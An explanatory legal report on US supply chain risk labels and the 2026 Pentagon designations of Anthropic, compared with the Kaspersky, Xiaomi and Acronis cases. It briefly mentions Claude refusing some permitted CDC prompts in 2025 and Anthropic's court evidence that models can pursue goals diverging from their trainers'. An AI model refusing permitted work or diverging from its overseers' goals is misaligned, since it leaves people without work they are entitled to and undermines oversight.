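# Government security labels on AI developers, and the use of a firm's own safety statements against it

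## How the US government labels a supplier a security risk

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding by a US government agency that buying from a supplier could expose government systems to sabotage, manipulation or similar harm. It lets the agency exclude that supplier. On March 3, 2026 the Department of War (DoW, the Trump administration's name since September 2025 for the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon) issued two such designations, under two different statutes, against Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic had refused to give up contractual bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The company sued over both labels and got opposite results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), held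 one label unlawful and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority relied partly on the company's own admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, according to an Associated Press story, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, on the news site myMotherLode. Yet the same judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. The wording of the two statutes partly explains the different results. It is harder to determine when a developer's statements about the limits and dangers of its own models are fair evidence that it is a risk, and when an agency cites them to cover another motive.

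### Declining to buy, ending a contract, excluding a supplier

An agency that does not want a supplier can buy from someone else, which is its mildest option. Agencies set their own requirements, and a vendor that will not meet them loses the sale. The California court ruled against the government on nearly every claim but still wrote that DoW is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

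An agency can also end an existing contract, because federal contracts ordinarily include a clause that lets the government terminate for its own convenience, without showing that the contractor did anything wrong. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, DoW did not wind down its contract with Anthropic "through ordinary procurement channels."

Neither step affects anyone else. For example, a defense contractor that uses Claude to write logistics software for the Army can keep doing so if DoW cancels its own Claude contract, because the contractor's arrangement with Anthropic is separate.

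Under both statutes, the agency may refuse consent when one of its contractors wants to hire an excluded firm as a subcontractor, or may direct the contractor to leave that firm out. The label can therefore restrict companies that have no complaint about the supplier. *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes a standard clause that DoW contracts may contain, FAR 52.204-30, from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. A contractor bound by the clause may not use the excluded source's products "as part of the performance" of the contract, whether or not those products reach the government. It must make a reasonable inquiry into its own use, report anything it finds within three business days, and submit a mitigation plan within ten.

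How much counts as "performance" is unclear. A legal analysis in the National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), gives the examples of a human resources or accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the contract, and a third-party program with Claude embedded that staff use across the whole company. Some contractors may therefore drop Anthropic's products entirely, which means a supplier can lose customers the order never named.

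Exclusion of this kind also differs from debarment, the general procedure for barring a contractor from federal work. A contractor facing debarment gets notice and a chance to respond. Section 3252 of Title 10, the defense procurement statute behind the label that the California court reviewed, requires neither for the supplier. The court supposed that Congress omitted these protections because most hostile adversaries are foreign actors without a right to due process, the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment guarantees before the government takes something away.

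### Section 3252 and Section 4713 side by side

Section 3252, now titled *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, dates to 2010, when, according to the California court, Congress was concerned that a globalized information technology industry had left DoW's networks open to attack. The other label is based on Section 4713 of Title 41 (*Public Contracts*), which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Its use is not limited to the military.

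| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense, or the Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force | The head of any executive agency, who may delegate no lower than one level below the deputy secretary |
| Advice beforehand | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials | A joint recommendation from the chief acquisition officer and the chief information officer |
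| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security; less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two, with a statement of which procurements the exclusion covers |
| Notice to the supplier | None | Notice and 30 days to reply; the agency may postpone this in an urgent case |
| Reach | National security systems and items bought for inclusion in them | Information technology of nearly every kind |
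| Court | No special court | The D.C. Circuit only |

Section 3252 defines supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or "otherwise subvert" it, at any stage from design to maintenance, so as to surveil, disrupt or degrade it. Section 4713 is broader. It covers acts by "any person", adds "extract data" to the list of acts, and replaces "otherwise subvert" with "otherwise manipulate". It also covers acts meant to "manipulate" how a product functions, where Section 3252 has "degrade". Congress defined neither "adversary" nor "manipulate" in these sections, so judges had to interpret them. The D.C. Circuit found a requirement of bad motive in the wording of Section 3252 but not in that of Section 4713.

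Section 3252 used to be harder to invoke. Until December 2024 the Secretary first needed a joint recommendation from the department's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security. The acquisition chief also had to concur in the final decision. Congress replaced these requirements with a duty to consult and removed a rule against delegating the decision to lower officials. DoW did not update its regulations to match. As the California court noted, they still call for a risk assessment by the intelligence under secretary, so a Secretary can comply with the amended statute and still break the department's own rule.

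Both statutes require the official to state in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The official must then notify committees of Congress and explain which milder measures the agency considered and why they were inadequate. The law therefore treats excluding a supplier differently from not buying from it. If an agency could remove the danger by letting a contract lapse or by testing the product before use, it has to explain why that was not enough.

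Only Section 4713 gives the supplier a chance to respond. Normally, the agency tells the company that officials have recommended excluding it or are considering doing so. The agency shares the information behind the recommendation as far as security allows, then waits up to 30 days for a written response and considers it before deciding. The process is confidential until the decision. If the agency head determines that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency may decide first and give notice later, and it may act on the decision within 60 days. It must then give the notice as soon as practicable, promptly consider the company's response, and change the decision if the response warrants it. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth used this exception against Anthropic.

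Section 3252 has an unusual provision on secrecy instead. The Secretary may limit disclosure of the reasons for an exclusion after finding that the danger of revealing them outweighs the danger of keeping them back. Once the Secretary has done so, the action is not open to review "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court". (A bid protest is a challenge by a company that lost a contract. It is not obvious from the wording whether Congress meant to close off only those protests or every kind of lawsuit.)

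Section 4713 reaches much further than Section 3252. Section 3252 concerns national security systems, which include systems for intelligence work, command and control of forces, and weapons. DoW's procurement rules exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract. Government lawyers conceded further limits in the California case, according to an April 2026 article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. They conceded that DoW's contractors could keep using Claude for work outside DoW, and that a contractor could use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, since Anthropic would not then be a subcontractor. A&O Shearman thinks that Section 4713 might cover this second use. The section's "covered articles" include all types of cloud services and any product with embedded or incidental information technology.

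Sections 3252 and 4713 allow exclusions only in a "covered procurement", broadly one in which supply chain risk figures in the choice of supplier or in a clause of the contract. A designation by DoW applies to DoW's purchasing, and the Associated Press reported that the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the federal government as a whole. Unlike Section 3252, Section 4713 requires the agency head to review each determination every year, does not allow exclusion based on foreign ownership alone, and grants this authority only through the end of 2033.

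Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the two laws have different rules for court review. Congress named no particular court for Section 3252, so Anthropic could challenge that label in a district court in California, where it relied on the Constitution and on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. Under Section 4713, a company must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice, and only the Supreme Court can review the result, according to the rules printed with the U.S. Code's *Requirements for executive agencies*. The D.C. Circuit must set an exclusion aside if it finds the decision arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's authority, procedurally defective, or without substantial support in the evidence. The company may never see some of that evidence, because the government gives classified material to the judges alone and it stays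 sealed after the case ends. Anthropic filed both suits on March 9. It lost the D.C. Circuit case and asked the full court on October 13 to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That case was still open in November.

### What an AI developer sells, and what it says about it

It is unclear how words like "subvert" and "manipulate" apply to an AI company, and much depends on what the company hands over. Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to produce answers or, when it has access to other software, to carry out tasks. Anthropic trains it further to follow human intentions more reliably, a process developers call alignment, and the customer receives the resulting model. According to evidence that Anthropic filed in California and the government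 did not rebut, a model that DoW has deployed does not change on its own, and the company cannot alter it or shut it down.

To update a model, a developer trains a new one rather than patching the old one like ordinary software. The customer then replaces the old model, and whatever the developer put into the new one during training reaches the customer with it. DoW and the cloud companies that host Claude test each replacement before the department approves it for operations, and Anthropic does not run those tests.

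The usage policy lists things the customer agrees not to do. Anthropic's policy for DoW always contained the two bans, but it was looser than the commercial policy and allowed, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. For Claude Gov, the versions of Claude that Anthropic built for national security customers, the policy is only a contractual promise. Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or see the prompts that DoW enters.

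If a user breaks a usage policy, the model may well do the task anyway, leaving the developer with a claim for breach of contract. But a model trained to refuse a task will tend to refuse it even when the contract allows it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix it.

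"Safety language" here means what a developer says about the limits, failures or dangers of its own models. It turns up in several places:

- Contracts: the ban on mass surveillance of Americans in the usage policy.
- Research: the studies that Anthropic regularly publishes on the effects of language models on society.
- Essays: a long piece of January 2026 in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments.
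- Interviews: Amodei's conversation with the *New York Times* on February 12, 2026, on the same subject.
- Court papers: Anthropic's evidence that models, Claude included, can produce answers that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little human supervision.

These statements serve different purposes. A contract term binds the customer, a research result is a finding that other people can check, and an essay argues for a policy. A company writes court papers to win a case, so it has good reason to be both exact and selective in them.

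### Four legal terms

Under national security deference, judges give weight to the executive's assessment of a threat because officials have information and responsibilities that courts lack. Judges still decide for themselves whether officials followed the statute and the Constitution.

The administrative record is the file of documents an agency had before it when it made its decision. A court reviews the decision on that file and ordinarily disregards reasons that government lawyers think of later. For Section 4713, Congress defined the record more narrowly, as the information the official "relied upon", so it should not include an essay that nobody at the agency used.

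Officials act on a pretext when the reason they give is not their real reason. Direct proof of pretext is rare, so courts usually infer it from circumstances such as timing, changing explanations, or conduct that would make no sense if the officials believed what they said.

First Amendment retaliation is official punishment of a person or firm for constitutionally protected speech. The speaker has to show that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, and the government can respond that it would have done the same thing anyway. Pretext is often evidence of retaliation, but either can occur without the other. For example, an official who calls a supplier a security risk to steer its contract to a friend is using a pretext but isn't punishing the supplier for speech.

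## Earlier labels on foreign firms: Kaspersky and Xiaomi

Two companies had already fought US security labels in court when Anthropic sued. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian maker of antivirus software, lost in 2018, and Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, won in 2021. Officials used neither Section 3252 nor Section 4713 against them. Kaspersky's software had to come off federal computers, while Americans could no longer buy Xiaomi's shares. Officials had collected far more evidence against Kaspersky than against Xiaomi, yet the judges examined the evidence against Xiaomi much more closely.

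### The directive against Kaspersky

Eugene Kaspersky founded Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based company, in 1997. Members of Congress began asking in early 2017 why federal agencies relied on the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). That May, six intelligence chiefs, including the directors of the CIA and the National Security Agency, told a Senate committee that they would not be comfortable with Kaspersky software on their own computers. Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in July to offer information and meetings, and DHS replied in August that it would be in touch shortly. The company next heard from DHS on September 13, when the department ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky products.

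The order was a binding operational directive, which DHS can issue to other agencies to protect federal systems from a "known or reasonably suspected" threat. Agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky's products on their systems, 60 days to plan the removal and 90 days to start it. The directive exempted national security systems.

Acting Secretary Elaine Duke relied mainly on six points. Agencies were using the products, and the company planned to sell them more. Antivirus software has broad access to a machine's files and high privileges on it. Kaspersky's products automatically sent users' data to servers in Russia or accessible from it. Russia had attacked US government systems and would probably do so again. The company and its officials had ties to the Russian government, particularly its intelligence services. Finally, Russian law let those services request or compel a company's help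 and intercept communications crossing Russian networks.

Antivirus software must be able to inspect everything on a machine to work, so whoever controls it can do a great deal of damage. According to a DHS technical center, they could copy a file off the machine under the pretext of checking it for malware, install malicious code disguised as a security update, withhold an update the machine needs, or set the software to ignore particular malicious files.

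Duke did not claim that any of this had happened. She wrote that the "crux" was the Russian government's ability to exploit the software's access, with or without the company's help, and that this risk existed whether or not anyone had already misused the products. In its complaint against the later act of Congress, Kaspersky Lab (2018) noted that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. That is a fair point about the company's conduct, but it does not answer Duke's argument, which rested only on the software's deep access and a hostile state's power to use it.

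Most of this evidence concerned how the software works, where the data goes, and which laws apply, which someone outside the company could check. DHS obtained a report on Russian law from Peter Maggs, a law professor at the University of Illinois, who supported its reading. The evidence on the company's ties to Russian intelligence was easier to dispute. It included licenses from the FSB, the Russian security service, and reports that Eugene Kaspersky was close friends with intelligence officers. The company objected that DHS relied on anonymous and uncorroborated sources. Duke had also seen classified material, but she wrote that the unclassified information supported her decision.

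Kaspersky could respond before the 90 days ran out. It filed a long submission on November 10 and met DHS officials on November 29. On December 6 Duke kept the directive unchanged, and one of her assistant secretaries, Jeanette Manfra, answered the company's arguments in about 18 pages. Duke had also explained why she did not use debarment, which would have applied only to future contracts and left the installed software in place. Sections 3252 and 4713 require a similar explanation.

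### Why Kaspersky lost in court

Congress went further within days. Section 1634 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018 barred the whole federal government from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or services starting October 1, 2018. Unlike the directive, it made no exception for military or intelligence systems.

Kaspersky filed two lawsuits. In one it argued that DHS had violated the Administrative Procedure Act and denied it due process. In the other it argued that Section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws.

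The judge dismissed the suit against the directive for lack of standing, which requires an injury that a court can remedy. Canceling the directive would not have helped the company, because Section 1634 covered more products and more agencies than the directive did. No court ever ruled on whether Duke's reasons, or the long administrative record DHS had compiled, justified the directive.

Kaspersky appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the court that would later hear Anthropic's petition. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Judge David Tatel wrote for a unanimous panel that upheld both dismissals. The government conceded that Section 1634 singled out Kaspersky, so the bill of attainder claim depended on whether the ban counted as punishment.

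The most important of the three tests that courts use here compares a law's burden with its stated purpose. A slightly excessive burden does not prove that Congress meant to punish, but judges may infer that intent if the burden is so disproportionate that the purpose looks like a "smokescreen". Courts infer pretext in much the same way.

Tatel thought the ban fitted its purpose well. Congress had heard expert testimony that Russia could use Kaspersky's products to get into federal systems, and it responded by removing them. He stressed that the ban covered only the government's own use and that everyone else could still buy the products. The direct loss was also small. Federal licenses were worth less than $54,000 in September 2017, about 0.03% of the American subsidiary's annual US sales, according to Kaspersky's own evidence to the district court.

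Kaspersky suggested that Congress could have taken a milder approach by setting an end date, allowing the products if the company left Russia, banning hardware and software but not services, or leaving the matter to debarment. Tatel answered that each alternative would either have protected federal computers less well or spared the company little. Congress also did not have to deal with every risky supplier at once, since the experts had warned about Kaspersky in particular.

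The company also argued that the law branded it as disloyal, as some historical punishments had branded people. Tatel replied that a company's reputation is a commercial asset and that losing it causes no psychological harm. He compared the ban to a customer taking its business elsewhere, though he left open whether Congress could ever brand a corporation so severely that it amounted to punishment. Kaspersky's only evidence of a motive to punish was a newspaper essay and a press release by Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who sponsored the ban. Tatel read both as expressing a wish to protect federal systems. Even if Shaheen had wanted to punish the company, he wrote, nothing showed that other members shared her motive.

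The ruling is weaker evidence about Kaspersky itself than it may appear. The case ended on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they could support a legal claim. Tatel used the congressional hearings to establish what Congress had heard, without deciding whether the witnesses were right. He concluded that Congress could reasonably act on such warnings, but he did not find that Kaspersky had helped Russian intelligence.

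To show that losing one customer would not drive Kaspersky out of its line of work, Tatel also cited the company's description of itself as one of the world's largest privately owned cybersecurity companies. He took the statement to mean what it said and drew a conclusion that followed from it, which was a more limited use of a firm's words than the Pentagon made of Xiaomi's.

### Xiaomi and its annual report

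A 1998 law, Section 1237, required the Pentagon to list "Communist Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The Pentagon did not publish a list until June 2020. It named 20 companies then and added 15 more that year. In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from buying the listed companies' securities, and he later required holders to sell them within a year. The Pentagon added Xiaomi on January 14, 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, without giving a reason.

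The reasons came out only because Xiaomi sued. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), described a two-page memorandum in which Pentagon officials set out the legal criteria, cited two facts and concluded that Xiaomi met the criteria. Both facts came from Xiaomi's annual report for 2019:

- Lei Jun, the company's founder and chief executive, had received a state award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". The officials attributed the award to a ministry that helps to manage "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of making civilian companies support its armed forces.
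- Xiaomi planned to invest heavily over five years in 5G mobile networks and artificial intelligence. An earlier Pentagon report had called both technologies essential to modern military operations.

Government lawyers told Contreras that they did not plan to rely on any other evidence. They argued that the two facts were enough when considered together and in light of China's strategy.

Contreras considered each fact in context. Xiaomi sells consumer electronics, and its main competitors already sold phones with 5G and AI features, so its products would soon be obsolete if it refused to invest in those technologies. He was troubled that if such investment made a firm a military company, the Pentagon could list any Chinese company whose technology also had military uses, and apparently even American technology companies with Chinese subsidiaries. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received Lei's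 award since 2004, including the leaders of an infant formula company and a barley wine producer and the maker of a well-known chili sauce. A local district had nominated Lei, and a committee from several ministries had chosen him.

He called the evidence "two generally innocuous facts derived from the company's annual report". He objected that the officials had written nothing to connect these facts to their conclusion, and that a reasonable person could hardly infer one from the other. He did not object to the use of an annual report, which is a sensible place to learn what a company is investing in, and the report's accuracy did not affect the outcome. An agency may quote a firm accurately and still have no case if the quoted facts are equally true of many firms that nobody considers dangerous.

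The officials had also misquoted the law. Section 1237 covers a company that is owned or controlled by, or affiliated with, the Chinese military or a government ministry. It also covers a company "owned or controlled by" an entity affiliated with China's defense industry. In the memorandum, the officials left out this second requirement of ownership or control, so affiliation with the defense industry was enough by itself.

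The remaining dispute was over the word "affiliated". Government lawyers proposed dictionary meanings broad enough to cover companies with a "common purpose" or "shared characteristics". Contreras chose a narrower meaning, requiring that one company effectively control the other or that both be under common ownership or control. The Pentagon used much the same definition in its regulations. Under that definition Xiaomi did not qualify, because its founders and an independent board controlled it.

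Contreras accepted that judges owe the executive extra deference on national security, and he asked only whether a reasonable mind might accept the Pentagon's evidence as adequate. The Pentagon still failed this lenient test. He doubted that much was at stake for national security, since the government had not used the listing power for almost twenty years and its lawyers conceded that they could not identify any transfer of technology from Xiaomi to the Chinese state.

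The harm to Xiaomi was much easier to show. By mid-February its share price had fallen 9.5%, cutting its market value by about $10 billion, while its competitors' shares rose. A European customer had dropped a planned partnership. Contreras also counted the damage to Xiaomi's reputation. Tatel had discounted such damage to Kaspersky, but he was deciding whether it made a law a punishment, while Contreras was deciding whether Xiaomi would suffer harm that money could not later repair.

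On March 12, 2021, three days before the restrictions were to begin, Contreras issued a preliminary injunction blocking them while the case continued. He had found that Xiaomi was highly likely to win, but this was not a final judgment. In May the Pentagon told the court that it would reverse the listing, according to Law360's *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense et al*, a page of news reports on the case. The two sides then proposed an order that relied on the reasons in Contreras's opinion (*Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2021).

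The two outcomes are therefore weak evidence of which company was more dangerous. DHS had a much better case than the Pentagon. It had explained how the harm could happen, through the software's privileges, the servers and the laws that gave Russian intelligence its leverage, and it had answered the company's objections in writing. The Pentagon's evidence was an award and an investment plan. But Contreras also had to answer a harder question, whether an agency had enough evidence to satisfy a statute, while Tatel had to decide only whether Congress was punishing someone. If Congress had not passed Section 1634, a judge might have examined the DHS directive as closely as Contreras examined the Xiaomi listing, and we can only guess whether the directive would have survived.

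### The first FASCSA order, against Acronis

The government published its first order under FASCSA, the 2018 act that contains Section 4713, on September 15, 2025. In the order, the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity and data protection company, from purchases by the intelligence agencies and required them to remove its products from their systems, as described in Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). The official entry on the government's contracting website, reproduced in the law firm Wiley's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security* (2025), refers readers to a notice sent to Acronis for the reasons, so outsiders cannot compare the evidence with that in the other cases. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply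 Chain Security Act* (2025) calls it the first "public" order, a reasonable qualification because the official entry lists the order as active from July 11, two months before it was published.

The Acronis order also followed a different process from the label on Anthropic. An interagency council recommends such an order, and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Homeland Security may then issue it for the systems under their authority. Anthropic was challenging a notice under Section 4713, according to the cover of TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). That section lets a single agency act without the council.

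### An American supplier in 2026

Kaspersky, Xiaomi and Acronis are all foreign companies. The arguments against Kaspersky and Xiaomi depended on a foreign government's power over the company or ties to it, and the strongest evidence against Kaspersky was the law of Russia, where it had its headquarters. Anthropic is an American company, so no hostile state governs it in that way.

The label on Anthropic was also initially meant to reach further than the ban on Kaspersky. Tatel had given weight to the fact that Kaspersky's other customers could still buy from it, but Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers retreated from that statement in the California court, and it has no legal effect, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

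The Anthropic dispute also had a different origin. The Pentagon was already using Claude, and the dispute began over two conditions that Anthropic had put on Claude's use. Kaspersky and DHS were not arguing about contract terms, and Kaspersky's representatives even discussed with DHS the company's intention not to seek federal business. Xiaomi was fighting for access to American investors.

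## The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025 to February 2026

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, applied from the start. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute as undisputed fact in its August 2026 ruling, but much of that account comes from sworn declarations by Anthropic's executives. Most of the rest comes from emails and other documents that the government put in the administrative record.

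### Claude inside the Pentagon

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets defense contractors, examined Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance to support classified projects. In June 2025 DoW and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, authorized Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work that agencies do in the cloud. In July DoW's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won awards with the same ceiling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In August GSA agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

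Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California lawsuit, cites press reports that Claude was the Pentagon's most widely used advanced AI model and the only one on its classified systems. Anthropic also says its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, and the government did not dispute this.

These approvals are good evidence that officials did not then regard the two restrictions as a danger, since the restrictions were already in the policy when they gave the approvals. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic could never be a risk. A facility clearance mainly concerns a company's ownership, senior staff and handling of secrets, and a cloud authorization concerns the security of the hosting. Neither process covers whether a vendor might train its next model to behave differently.

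### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, DoW's own AI platform. DoW told Anthropic it would have to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for anything the law allows. Later in the year, according to Anthropic, DoW extended the demand to every existing and future deployment. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made such a clause mandatory in all DoW AI contracts as part of a new AI strategy.

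Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them. Amodei told CBS News that the disagreement did not affect about 98 to 99 percent of uses, according to the trade news site PPC Land. This is his own estimate, and it doesn't measure how much the remaining 1 or 2 percent might matter to a military.

Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, who later wrote the memorandum that justified the label. They exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. The California court described these private talks as consistently respectful. On January 15, Amodei explained Anthropic's proposals in detail. He wrote that they came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.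 Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses. Amodei also offered more than once to help the department move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

### Why Anthropic kept the two restrictions

Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons was mostly technical. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to power these weapons, which he defined as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defense. He also supported the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine. He had offered to work with DoW on making the systems more reliable, but by his account DoW did not accept.

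A language model draws each answer from a range of probable ones, so it can give different answers to the same question, and it can state something false with confidence. An analyst who reads a faulty summary may notice the mistake, but if a weapon picks its own targets and fires, nobody can catch a mistake in time.

This reason has a gap, because Anthropic says it never trained or tested Claude for autonomous warfare, and so had not measured how often Claude would choose the wrong target. It was sensible for a manufacturer to warn a customer against an untested use, but DoW could have answered the warning by running its own tests.

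Anthropic's case against mass surveillance was also partly technical. It told DoW that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that using AI for surveillance can amplify the effect of any mistake. Most of the case concerned the law. Amodei wrote that under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but powerful AI could automatically assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, across a whole population. Congress wrote the existing rules before this was possible.

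Amodei accepted that some of the surveillance he wanted to prevent might be legal, so a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes could not satisfy him. The ban did not cover foreign intelligence or counterintelligence work, which he said he supported.

The surveillance ban is harder to defend as a manufacturer's safety advice than the ban on autonomous weapons. The reason for the weapons ban would weaken if engineers one day made such weapons reliable. Amodei would presumably still object to mass surveillance if Claude did it perfectly, because he thought it incompatible with democratic values. Anthropic openly told the court that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

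### The Pentagon's objection to a vendor's veto

Pentagon officials objected to a private company dictating how the government uses technology in warfare, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). They denied that the dispute was over lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and said that all of their uses of the technology would be lawful.

There is a serious argument for DoW's position. Congress and the courts set limits on what the military may do, and voters can remove the officials who command it, but nobody elected Amodei. If he thinks the law on buying personal data is out of date, he can lobby Congress to change it, as any citizen can. Writing his view into a contract would bind the military to a rule that Congress had not passed. DoW also buys AI from several companies, and if each attached its own list of forbidden lawful uses,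 officers would have to remember which model they could use for which task.

The restrictions are also hard to apply in practice, because someone has to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance, or how much human oversight keeps a weapon from being autonomous. Missile defense is a borderline case, since an interceptor may have only seconds to act. NBC News reported on February 25, in a story Anthropic cites in its complaint, that the company would allow the military to use its AI for missile defense. That settles one case, but the Pentagon could reasonably object to needing Anthropic's answer.

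In a later declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told DoW at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. The California court read this as an offer to be flexible, and it found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policies. Both readings can be right, because a ban with exceptions is looser than a flat ban, but an officer who needs an exception during an operation still has to call a company executive.

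Calling the policy a veto overstates the power Anthropic would have had, because it was a contractual promise that the company had no technical means to enforce. DoW had also accepted both restrictions in its earlier agreements, and Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, they had not hindered the military's use of its models.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, but accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The Justice Department told the California court in March that Anthropic's terms of service had "become unacceptable to the Executive Branch", according to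 Bloomberg's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026). On either account, the Pentagon had a good reason to stop buying Claude, but it needed a further reason to call Anthropic a security risk.

### The dispute becomes public

Amodei published his essay on AI abuses in January, and newspapers began reporting on the negotiations. They quoted Hegseth saying that DoW would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise". On February 16, four days after Amodei's *New York Times* interview, Axios reported, citing an unnamed Pentagon source, that the department was close to cutting ties with Anthropic and labeling it a supply chain risk. The source said that separating the department from Anthropic would be painful, and that DoW would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand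 like this".

Relations had worsened over the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. News reports said the forces had used Claude in the raid. Someone at Anthropic then contacted Palantir, a data analysis company that supplies the military and had helped bring Claude into military systems. According to Fortune (2026), a Palantir executive took the contact as disapproval of Claude's use in the raid and passed the details to the Pentagon. Anthropic told the magazine that it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon and that its conversations with industry partners had covered only routine technical matters.

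The California court described what appears to be the same exchange without naming the operation or the vendor. The record did not show whether the Anthropic executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the task, the task's legality or something else. The government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and before the end of February Amodei had assured DoW that the company did not object to it. The exchange is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with an operation, but it helps explain the Pentagon's alarm, because officials heard of it secondhand while they were already arguing about who controlled Claude.

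### The meeting of February 24 and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. According to Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. But he also said that DoW had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to tampering.

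He then set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27. If Anthropic had not agreed to "all lawful uses" by then, DoW would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He warned that DoW might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

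Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the President require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders. In 2020, the first Trump administration invoked it to get ventilators from General Motors.

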